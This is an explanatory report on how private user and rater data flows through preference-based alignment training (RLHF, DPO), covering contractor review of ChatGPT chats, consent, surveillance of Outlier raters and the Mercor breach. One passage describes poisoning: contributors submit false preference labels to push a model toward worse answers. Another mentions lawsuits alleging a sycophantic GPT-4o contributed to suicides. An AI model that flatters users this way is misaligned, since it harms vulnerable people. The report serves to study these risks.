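# Private human data in AI alignment: privacy and security risks, and how to train on it robustly

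## What private data does alignment training use, and where does it go?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a vast body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that can continue almost any passage, whether or not the continuation is true, useful or safe. In alignment training, developers then adjust the model so that it behaves as people want. Nobody knows how to write down what people want as a formula, so developers gather examples of it by showing someone two answers to the same request and asking which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, explains that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one themselves.

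The basic unit of this data is the preference record, which contains a prompt (the text a person typed), two candidate answers, and a person's choice between them. The choice is called the label, and the person who makes it is called a rater, whether paid or not.

The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI took prompts that customers had typed into a test page on its website, hired about 40 contractors to rank the model's answers, and trained the model to give the kind of answers they ranked highly. The data therefore included both the customers' requests and the contractors' judgements.

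### One record, from typing to storage

In a hypothetical case, a woman tells a chatbot that she is 34, has taken the antidepressant sertraline for two years, and has just found out that she is pregnant. She asks whether she should stop taking it. The system produces two answers. Answer A explains the risks of stopping and of continuing, and includes advice not to stop suddenly and to call her doctor this week. Answer B is a one-line refusal to discuss medical matters. A rater picks A.

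The rater may be a contractor, who reads the woman's message to judge the answers. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, usually through specialist vendors. A small contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The rater may also be the woman herself, because many products now show users two answers side by side or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. Some companies train on these clicks, and others use them only to compare models. Developers also use AI systems for part of the judging, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

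Stored feedback often includes more than the rating itself. When a user of Anthropic's Claude presses a thumbs button, the company keeps the whole conversation for up to five years, along with any custom styles or preferences, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic detaches the feedback from the user's ID before using it, and may train on it. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but does not train on business customers' data by default. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in training data, but does not specify them.

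These precautions help, but they only deal with identifiers, and in the invented case the story itself is sensitive. A filter that strips out names, addresses and phone numbers would leave the woman's message unchanged. If she had also mentioned her workplace and clinic, a colleague could probably recognise her without a user ID. She also cannot fully take the message back. Anthropic tells its users that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but not out of training runs already under way or models already trained.

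### From the record to the finished model

To learn from choices, developers need a rule that connects them to something a computer can maximise. The usual one is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. Write $y_w$ for the answer that the rater chose and $y_l$ for the other. The probability of that choice depends on the gap $d$ between the two scores:

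$$\Pr(\text{the rater picks } y_w) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. The win rate depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

Nobody can observe the scores, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. It is typically a language model whose last layer now puts out a single number. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

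$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference records. If the reward model at first scores the refusal one point above the useful answer about sertraline, this record adds 1.31 to the loss. Once the useful answer leads by a point, the record adds only 0.31. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. Their contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so a single prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs.

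In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then tunes the language model $\pi_\theta$ to write answers that the reward model scores highly:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The last term measures how far the model has drifted from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the version before this stage, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. Without this penalty, the model tends to produce odd answers that the reward model scores too highly. The algorithm most associated with early RLHF is proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each step changes the model by a limited amount.

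Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reward model. For any given reward, the best solution to the RLHF problem has an exact formula. Turned round, that formula expresses the reward of an answer through the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and under the reference model, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley and Terry's rule uses only the gap between two rewards, the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), in which $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of the two probabilities:

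$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO is now a standard method and that OpenAI offers it to customers for tuning its GPT-4.1 models.

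For privacy, the two routes differ in which network trains on the raw records. Under RLHF, the reward model trains on the prompt, both answers and the label. The language model then trains on prompts and scores, never directly on labels, but those prompts may well include the woman's message. For the PPO stage, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts, all from customers. DPO has no separate reward model. It trains the public-facing model directly on each record, raising the probability of the chosen answer's wording and lowering that of the rejected one. Developers often train the model on answers from the same records beforehand, so it can train on some of the text twice. The equations show only that information from the records can enter the model, and it takes experiments to find out whether an outsider can extract a record from the finished model.

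### Which parts are private

| Part of the record | In the invented case | Whom it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Her message about sertraline and pregnancy | The user |
| Answers | The advice and the refusal | The user, if an answer repeats her details |
| Label | A over B | The rater |
| Rater's identity and demographics | A worker number, age, religion, country | The rater |
| Account context | Stored notes from earlier chats ("memories"), custom instructions | The user, including facts absent from this conversation |

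Account context is an easily overlooked source of private data. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how commercial chatbots usually tailor their answers by placing information about the user in the model's input, next to the prompt. If a stored note records an earlier miscarriage, answer A might mention it and so reveal more than the question does.

Much of the technical research on private alignment protects only the labels. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual justification that the prompts are already public. That is reasonable for some datasets. Jiang and colleagues cite one that OpenAI used to train a summariser, in which the prompts are public Reddit posts, a model wrote the summaries, and only the raters' choices are private. But they accept that protecting the labels is not enough when the prompts are sensitive,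 as the message about sertraline is and some of the customer requests behind InstructGPT presumably were. Hiding the labels would not protect the people who wrote those prompts, only the raters.

How much a label reveals about the rater depends on the prompt and the answers. In the invented case it reveals hardly anything, since most people would prefer useful advice to a refusal. It reveals more if the prompt is "Does God exist?" and one answer argues for belief and the other against it, or if a parent asks whether to vaccinate a child and one answer is reassuring while the other dwells on side effects. The prompt and the answers may be public, and an observer who knows them needs only the label to learn which answer the rater found better. Jiang and colleagues warn that this kind of exposure could lead to harassment or to discrimination at work.

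However, the measured links between annotators' beliefs and the labels they choose are mostly weak. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about US elections. The strongest link, between an annotator's political ideology and the label "speculation", was 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The link between party affiliation and the label "conspiracy" was 0.07, and use of the label "satire" hardly varied between groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reviews earlier work with similar results, in which raters' attitudes to the subject predict their ratings better than age or gender does. The effects seem strongest where the content touches the rater's own identity, as when gay or transgender people judge homophobic text.

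A single label is usually weak evidence about a rater, but many labels from the same person can be strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that on a certain kind of question 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals pick the answer that leans right. An observer who starts at even odds and sees one right-leaning choice can be only 60% confident that the rater is conservative. If the observer instead sees fifty independent choices by the same rater, thirty leaning right and twenty left, the odds become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. Something similar happens with ordinary writing. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), language models could reliably identify people's politics from posts on Debate.org and Reddit, even posts that were not openly political, and accuracy rose substantially when the researchers combined the predictions for each user. The ID number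 that links a rater's choices may therefore be the most dangerous field in a preference dataset.

### Why developers want to know who answered

Developers could protect raters' privacy by discarding their ID numbers and all other information about them, but the reward model could not then account for differences between raters. Bradley and Terry's formula already ignores these differences, since it gives each answer one score regardless of who is judging. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that treating all raters as if they shared the same preferences can bias the reward model and leave the finished model poorly matched to the people it serves. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values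 at large.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They first surveyed them on their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, and countries of birth and residence, though participants could decline to answer. The survey also asked participants to describe their values in their own words. Of these people, 1,396 then talked with 21 language models and scored the answers. The researchers steered some of these conversations towards values or controversy. The dataset contains 68,371 scores, about 49 per person, each linked to that person's profile through a pseudonymous ID.

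The profiles let the researchers see differences between groups that anonymous scores would have hidden. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the ranking of models when they counted only participants in the United States, and one of the Mistral models rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. They also ran a simulation in which a group drawn from the participants picked its favourite model for everyone. A group of 100 white participants produced a better average outcome for the population than a representative group of the same size, but it left non-white people worse off, which the average alone would not have shown.

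Developers can also use such information during training. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used a lottery like those that select citizens' assemblies to draw a panel of 145 raters from PRISM. The panel matched the US adult population on seven traits, including religion and ethnicity, and the lottery requires someone to hold all seven facts about every rater. They then tested their models against 75 principles that a separate, representative panel of Americans had written. The models trained on the small panel's choices did better than those trained on the whole pool's.

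Hardly any other public data allows this sort of check. *PEARL* (2026), which compares the available datasets, lists PRISM as the only one that combines lasting user IDs, information about each user, numerical scores and several answers per prompt. Chatbot Arena is much larger, with roughly 200,000 users, but its votes are anonymous. Outsiders cannot access the companies' own data, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that they cannot tell whether a commercial model reflects even the instructions its raters received.

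Checking whose values a model has learned is a good reason to hold personal detail, but tailoring the model to each person so far looks like a weaker one. Two years after PRISM, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of its participants, with their consent to link the new data to the old, and had them compare models blind. One model had learned a set of numbers for each participant's ID, which stored some of that person's preferences in the model's parameters. Participants preferred it to an untailored model, but it did only marginally better than a model trained on everyone's pooled choices, which needed no IDs. This was one experiment with one fairly small model, and a richer history for each person might change the result.

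The detail in PRISM also makes it harder to protect participants' privacy. Its creators replaced names with pseudonyms, searched the text for identifying information and forbade users of the data to identify anyone, but they concede that "privacy risks remain", given how sensitive the conversations are.

### Whom to guard against

The people who could misuse a preference record get access to it at different stages, so a defence against one may do nothing to stop another.

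The collector and its staff, including any vendor or contractor who handles the records, are closest to the data and may see all of it unprotected. Users and raters can either trust them or insist on a system in which the collector never receives the true data. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) treats these as separate mathematical problems, one in which the learner holds the raw labels and one in which it receives only labels that a privacy mechanism has already processed.

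A thief can take any feedback the company has kept, and the company's privacy policy does not limit what the thief does with it. The risk depends on how much the company stores, whether it stores names with the answers, and how long it keeps them, since data can be stolen for as long as it is kept.

Someone who only uses the finished model cannot see the records and must work from the model's outputs, or from its parameters if the developer has published them. Jiang and colleagues assume a stronger version of this attacker, who has the trained model and its intermediate versions, already knows the prompt and both answers, and wants to learn only the label. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result, is mainly meant to protect against such attackers and does not stop an employee from opening the file that holds the records.

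A contributor who lies wants to change what the model learns, not to discover anyone's secrets. Submitting false choices for this purpose is called poisoning, and it requires no break-in because the developer has asked for the data. A false label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$ in the loss, so training pushes the model towards the worse answer. An occasional false label is hard to distinguish from honest disagreement, which is common. The contractors who trained InstructGPT had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, but Ouyang and colleagues found that they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

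## Who reads users' conversations, and did the users agree?

About 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT. By September 2026, OpenAI was paying hundreds of people to do similar work on real ChatGPT conversations, in a programme known internally as Project Lily. Cox (2026) described the programme in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published on the news site 404 Media, after seeing its instruction guides, workplace chat channels and rating system, and some users' prompts.

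### What the contractors do and see

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and receives a prompt that a ChatGPT user typed, sometimes as part of a whole conversation. The contractor reads it, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies that ChatGPT generated. For the message about sertraline, the summary might read "wants to know whether to stop an antidepressant while pregnant". This creates a second record of the woman's situation, which would not necessarily be deleted if her message were.

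The contractors mostly judge how the chatbot replies. They check whether a reply addresses the request, and they look for condescension, emojis, stock AI phrasing and sycophancy (flattering users or telling them what they want to hear). The chatbot must not pose as a person, so it may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to...", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). One guide asks for accurate help, but the contractors flag only obvious mistakes, and other teams probably check the facts. A contractor could therefore read about the woman's pregnancy and medication and approve the tone of the answer without checking whether the advice is right.

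Reviewers reportedly earn more than $50 an hour. One called the work "very rote" and said that the instructions keep changing and often contradict one another. This is a problem for the workers and for the data, because two reviewers who follow different versions of a rule will disagree even if they have the same preferences.

OpenAI withholds usernames from the contractors, but above some prompts they see a summary of the user's stored memories. It outlines what the person has used ChatGPT for before and sometimes where in the world they may live. A plausible reason to include it is that raters who can't see the memories can't tell whether ChatGPT used them well in a reply. But the summary can also attach private facts to a harmless request. A user who asks for a lasagne recipe might not mind a stranger reading her request, but she might mind a lot if the summary above it mentioned that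 she had come to ChatGPT for help with depression.

OpenAI told 404 Media that it runs conversations through its Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details, before contractors read them. It acknowledged that some sensitive details still get through. OpenAI instructs contractors to escalate any personal information they find, which they will already have read.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that 500 contractors each work 30 hours a week for 50 weeks and read six conversations an hour. They would read 4.5 million conversations a year. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so even if every conversation came from a different person, the contractors would read chats from only about one user in 200. On these invented but plausible figures, most people's chats would go unread in any given year, though heavy users would be more likely to have one read.

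Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that, like OpenAI, it uses human review to improve its models. It reviews conversations from users who switch on the relevant setting, and removes account identifiers first, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Google tells users in its Gemini chatbot that humans review some saved chats.

Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see. It makes an exception for projects on personalising its AI, where contractors may access "certain personal information". Tailoring a chatbot to its users gives the people who check it a reason to see more about those users, and OpenAI's memory summaries are another example. The PRISM follow-up found only a marginal benefit from such tailoring.

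### What a user can refuse

OpenAI trains on conversations from personal accounts by default, in effect treating users who do nothing as having agreed. Users can opt out by clicking "do not train on my content" in the company's privacy portal or by turning off training in ChatGPT's data controls, which also cover tasks given to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out, but this promise doesn't cover earlier ones. Someone who learned of Project Lily in September 2026 and opted out the same day therefore had no such assurance about her existing chats.

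Opting out of training also does not bar human readers. Separately from Project Lily, OpenAI reviews chats when it detects that a user may be planning to hurt someone. Its policy allows a limited number of authorised staff and service providers to access content for several purposes, only one of which is improving the models.

Users who have opted out can still choose to send feedback, and they may not realise how much they are sending. At Anthropic, clicking the thumbs-down button sends the whole conversation. If the woman clicked it to complain about the one-line refusal, she would also be sending details of her age, medication and pregnancy.

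OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. The first exception could well apply to the conversations in Project Lily, since OpenAI removes usernames before contractors see the chats. If so, a user could delete a chat from her history while a copy without her name stayed in the review system.

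A court order can override a company's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. In 2025, in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to retain consumers' ChatGPT content indefinitely. That duty ended on 26 September, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), but a month later the newspaper was still demanding that the company keep a set of user data from April to September. OpenAI opposed the demand, and its users had no say in it.

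### The case against OpenAI

Soon after the 404 Media report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that they accuse the company of misleading people about how private their conversations are, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of them without users' consent. The figure of millions is an allegation, though the calculation above suggests that a workforce of hundreds could review that many within a year. A court would have to decide whether the two can represent other users before it could rule for users as a group.

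OpenAI might defend Project Lily with an argument it has made in another case. A ChatGPT user in California claims that the company wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss her suit, arguing that she had accepted its terms of use and privacy policy, which "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). The same argument would fit Project Lily, since the contractors are third parties and the policy mentions service providers.

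The defence that users accepted the terms would be weaker in a third case, filed in a California federal court in October 2026. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young ChatGPT users without valid consent and trained its models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. The defence depends on whether the acceptance was valid, and a child who taps "agree" probably has not understood what the terms allow.

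### Is a disclosed setting the same as consent?

OpenAI can fairly say that it did not hide the practice. It tells users that it improves ChatGPT by further training on their conversations, its policy allows staff and service providers to access them, and it lets users opt out. Someone who read all of this carefully could have worked out that a contractor might see a chat.

Few people read that carefully, and the wording is easy to misunderstand. Users could easily take "training on conversations" to mean that software processes the text and nobody looks at it. They could take "access" to mean that an engineer occasionally opens a file to fix a fault. Neither phrase suggests that a workforce reads chats all day and writes summaries of what each user wanted. Before publication, 404 Media asked OpenAI to show where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer, but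 pointed to a help page after the article was published.

There is little direct evidence of what users believe. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users "don't" know people read their conversations and could not imagine a contractor analysing them. This is one person's informed guess. Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep their contents to itself, which suggests that the users who wrote them didn't expect a human reader. But a user who types "keep this between us" might only mean that the chatbot shouldn't bring the subject up again, and a handful of prompts can't show how many users believe that no person reads their chats. Researchers could ask a random sample of users who they think can see their chats, before telling them anything about human review.

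Even if most users don't know their conversations are read, a developer could argue that the reading is justified because it makes the models better for everyone. OpenAI lists "exposure to real-world problems and data" among the ways it improves its models. Real conversations might be hard to replace in training a model not to be sycophantic. A model is most likely to flatter when the user badly wants a particular answer, such as that a business plan is sound or that a quarrel was the other person's fault. A contractor who invents a business plan for the day's work has no stake in the reply and may not push back when the model criticises the plan. Sycophancy is also a serious fault, and several lawsuits allege that an overly sycophantic model, GPT-4o, contributed to users' suicides.

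This is a good argument for using real conversations, but it does not show that the users must be unaware. Anthropic limits its review to people who have switched a setting on, and PRISM's participants knew they were contributing to research. Developers' best reply is that volunteers are a poor substitute, because they may differ from other users and may choose their words more carefully when they know someone will read them. But that reply undermines the claim that users have agreed. If conversations are valuable because users are not thinking about a reader, then developers benefit when users have not taken in the disclosure, and they cannot easily claim that those same users knowingly accepted it.

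Users also share information about people who never agreed to any terms, such as a husband's drinking, a friend's diagnosis or an employee's poor work. These people have no account, haven't seen the terms and have no setting to turn off. Only removing their details or keeping human readers out of the conversations would help them, because better disclosure would reach only the users.

### What happens to the data if users know

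A plain notice beside the text box, saying that people may read the chat, would address most of the complaint about users' expectations. Developers can tell users this in the product itself, as Google does in Gemini. But users might then confide less, which could damage the data in two ways.

The first is that some people would opt out, and not at random. Suppose that 2% of a million conversations concern mental health, and that a new notice leads half of the people in those conversations to opt out, but only 10% of everyone else. The developer keeps 10,000 conversations about mental health and 882,000 about other things, so the share about mental health falls from 2% to 1.1%. The reward model is then trained on less data about a subject where a bad answer can do great harm. A developer who knows the original shares can partly correct this by giving each remaining conversation about mental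 health 1.8 times the weight of any other. This restores the balance between subjects, but it fully corrects the problem only if the people who stayed resemble those who left. If people with the most serious problems are the most likely to leave, the reweighted data will still make the typical problem look milder than it is.

The other kind of damage is harder to correct because it leaves no visible gap in the data. The woman might keep using the chatbot but leave out her pregnancy, asking only whether it is safe to stop taking sertraline. A rater would then judge the answers to that question and might prefer one that would be wrong for her. The label would be accurate for the question she asked and the record would look complete, so the developer could not tell that anything was missing, and reweighting the data would not recover it. She would also miss out on advice that takes her pregnancy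 into account.

Developers are well placed to measure how large either effect would be. A company could show the notice to a random half of its new users and compare how many in each half opt out, how much they write, and how often they mention health, money or family. If the two halves behaved alike, the main practical objection to a plain notice would disappear. A sharp difference would mean that many of the company's users had been writing with a false belief about who could read their words.

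Alternatively, the product could ask for consent at the end of a conversation, after showing the user exactly what a reviewer would see, including any summary of memories. Users would know what they were agreeing to, and would probably write more freely than under a standing warning. People would presumably share their dull conversations more readily than their painful ones, so the imbalance between subjects would remain, but a developer could estimate its size from the number of users who decline.

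## What is collected about paid raters, and what happened when it was stolen?

People who rate answers for a living have less choice about their own data than ChatGPT's users, who can opt out of training. The annotation companies that recruit raters for AI laboratories often demand their data as a condition of work. Much of the recent evidence concerns Outlier, a platform run by the American company Scale AI. Outlier's freelancers write prompts, rank answers and correct models' mistakes. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts their number at more than 900,000 and lists Meta, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic among Scale's customers.

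### The complaints against Outlier

noyb, a non-profit in Vienna that brings privacy cases, filed five complaints against Scale on 27 October 2026: two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. It acts for one Outlier worker in each. As Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains, the workers object to trackers on their devices, to repeated face checks, and to Scale's alleged failure to answer when they asked to see their own data.

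Much of the technical evidence comes from DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work, and Reversing.Works, a collective whose software analysis supports union action by gig workers. They published a joint report, *Surveillance at scale*, on 15 October. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) reports that they interviewed 35 workers and identified 16 programs that record biometric data, social media activity and behaviour on the platform. The complaints mention up to 19 trackers, but the difference may only be in how they were counted.

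Some of these trackers record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, DiPLab found that anyone with the resulting file could use it to reconstruct a video of the whole work session. If the video includes the text on the screen, it could expose the user as well as the rater. If a rater judged answers to the message about sertraline, for example, the file would then contain another copy of that message, which the user wouldn't know about. The video would also show which answer the rater picked and how long she hesitated, which might reveal more about her views than the label does.

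The researchers also traced where the data goes. Carrer reports that the programs send it to social networks and AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GroqCloud, without properly informing the workers or obtaining their valid explicit consent. The trackers include advertising tools from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" asked Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb. Sending data to Facebook is especially awkward because its parent company, Meta, owns 49% of Scale and buys data from it.

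For the identity check, workers must send ID documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification firm. According to the complaints, they have to repeat the check without being told why.

Scale told The Register, a technology news site, that the report's claims are unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that no regulator had established any wrongdoing by 3 November.

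Scale defends itself on two grounds, inaccuracy and consent. A regulator could test the claim of inaccuracy by opening the platform on a clean computer and recording what it sends and to whom. Consent is harder to settle, because a rater who refuses an identity check loses the job, whereas a ChatGPT user who refuses to let their chats be used for training keeps the chatbot. Outlier's workers are also in a weak position to object. They told DiPLab in interviews that they compete for batches of tasks, earn nothing while they wait, and get half pay if they overrun a limit of about 20 minutes. An automated system hands out the tasks using data about their performance and behaviour, so a worker may reasonably fear losing work if she blocks a tracker. The next section covers the conditions European law sets for valid consent.

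Mercor, a rival of Scale's, uses an AI system to interview applicants on video. Workers' lawsuits against it also concern software that takes screenshots of their computers, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). RTÉ reports that OpenAI has asked contractors, through a supplier called Handshake AI, to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from their past and current jobs. The contractors may have no right to share those files, and the customers or colleagues described in them have not consented to sharing them.

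### Why companies check who is rating

Annotation companies have good reason to check identities. Outlier bases pay on customary rates in each country, so the same task earns far more on a Canadian account than on a Kenyan one. People in poorer countries can profit by working on someone else's account, and there is a black market for such accounts. Two reporters infiltrated it for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*.

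The reporters first posed as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name and disguised his location with a Spanish home internet connection. Outlier sent a code to Bartolome's phone and then asked for his photo ID, and the reporters stopped there. The man claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work. The reporters then posed as "Tudor" and advertised for people to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings. Several people in Kenya replied, and one said the owner of a Canadian account was already giving him half.

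The size of this market is hard to estimate because much of the evidence consists of boasts by people who make money by cheating. One seller took $100 from the reporters for an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour, demanded $50 more, and never handed it over. Another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so the company catches some of these accounts. Outlier would not tell AlgorithmWatch whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud.

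A rater with a false identity may still do good work. A mathematician in Nairobi, for example, may check a proof as well as one in Toronto. But if a laboratory pays for raters in Spain to learn which answers suit people there, and the raters live elsewhere, it has bought the wrong data. False countries in the PRISM participants' profiles would have blurred the regional differences that the researchers found. A later section discusses how far false feedback can shift a finished model.

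Preventing fraud justifies some of Outlier's checks better than others. It is a good reason to ask for an ID document at sign-up, but that check alone would not have caught the scheme with Bartolome, who was willing to lend his real ID and phone number. The fraud would have begun later, when someone else started working. To catch it, a company has to check occasionally that the person working is the person in the document. This supports repeating the face check, at least at random or when an account's activity is unusual, and the company can tell workers why it does so.

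Typing patterns or a sudden change of device might also suggest that someone else is using an account, though such signals produce many false alarms when most workers are honest. Suppose that 5% of 900,000 accounts are shared, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 40,500 shared accounts and 42,750 honest ones, so more than half of those flagged would be honest. Flagged workers would need a way to contest the result, and the company would have to keep the evidence until they had done so. For the other 816,750 accounts, the company could calculate the signal and discard the keystrokes, so it would not need a replayable recording of everyone's working day to catch fraud.

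It does not justify advertising trackers. Outlier recruits on social networks, so a likely purpose of the trackers is to measure which adverts bring in workers. The company could do that on the sign-up page and switch the trackers off once the work begins.

Clients can sometimes avoid the identity problem by testing raters' work. For mathematics or code, they can mix in questions they already know the answers to and drop raters who fail. That doesn't work for judging whether an answer about religion is fair, because there is no correct choice to compare with, and the client needs to know whose opinion it is getting. Raters' identities therefore matter most on questions like this, where a leaked label would also reveal the most about the rater.

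### The Mercor breach

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In March 2026, thieves downloaded personal data from its systems.

According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the attack began two suppliers away, when a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that programmers use to scan software for security flaws. The group used Trivy to obtain the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. It then published two altered versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them. The altered versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but millions of developers use the library. The title of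 OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives the number of organizations exposed.

LiteLLM dates the altered versions to 24 March, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. The Next Web gives 27 March, but LiteLLM's own date is the better one, and it fits the letter that Mercor later sent to the people affected. In that letter, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), Mercor says that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data from them. Mercor also says that it "quickly detected and blocked the activity", although up to six days of access is long enough to copy a great deal.

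Mercor emailed its experts in early April to say it was investigating. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told the press it was "one of thousands of companies" caught up in the attack. By then Lapsus$, an extortion gang, had said that it held Mercor's data and had published samples. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims. It completed its investigation and began notifying individuals on 25 June, three months after the intruder got in.

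The accounts of what the thieves took come from parties with different interests. Mercor had reason to make the loss sound small in its public update (Mercor, 2026). Lapsus$, which was auctioning the data, and the plaintiffs' lawyers, whose complaint Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* summarises, would both benefit if it sounded large.

| | Mercor confirmed | Lapsus$ claimed | Plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|---|
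| People affected | "Only a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | No figure reported | More than 40,000 |
| Kind of data | Personal information, with the types blanked out in the published letter | Source code and database records; the samples appeared to include workplace messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI | Names, Social Security numbers, CVs, interview recordings and government ID |
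| Amount | No figure | Up to four terabytes | About 3 terabytes of video and ID, 211 gigabytes of candidate records and 939 gigabytes of code and internal data |

The plaintiffs' figures add up to about 4.15 terabytes, close to the gang's total, but they only weakly confirm it because the complaint cites public reporting that drew at least partly on the hackers' own claims. Those claims also varied. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that Lapsus$ claimed only "hundreds of gigabytes".

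The State of Indiana's *DB Year to Date Report 7 2026* (2026), a public list of breaches notified to the state, gives a better count of the people affected by the Mercor breach, recording 21,677 in total and 238 in Indiana. That total is about 0.4% of five million, so Mercor's phrase is accurate, though it may not convey that more than 21,000 people were affected. The register's total is little more than half the number the plaintiffs allege. The two figures may count different people, since the allegation covers customers as well as contractors, and the official total may leave out people whom American notification laws do not protect.

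The amount of video doesn't settle the matter either. Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, which would make three terabytes about 3,000 hours. That is roughly eight minutes each for 21,677 people or four and a half for 40,000, and either could be the length of a short interview.

### What the laboratories and the workers did

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects. Because Mercor worked for several laboratories at once, the theft may also have exposed how they choose and label training data. A rival could use those details to copy a laboratory's methods, which are harder to reconstruct than a dataset.

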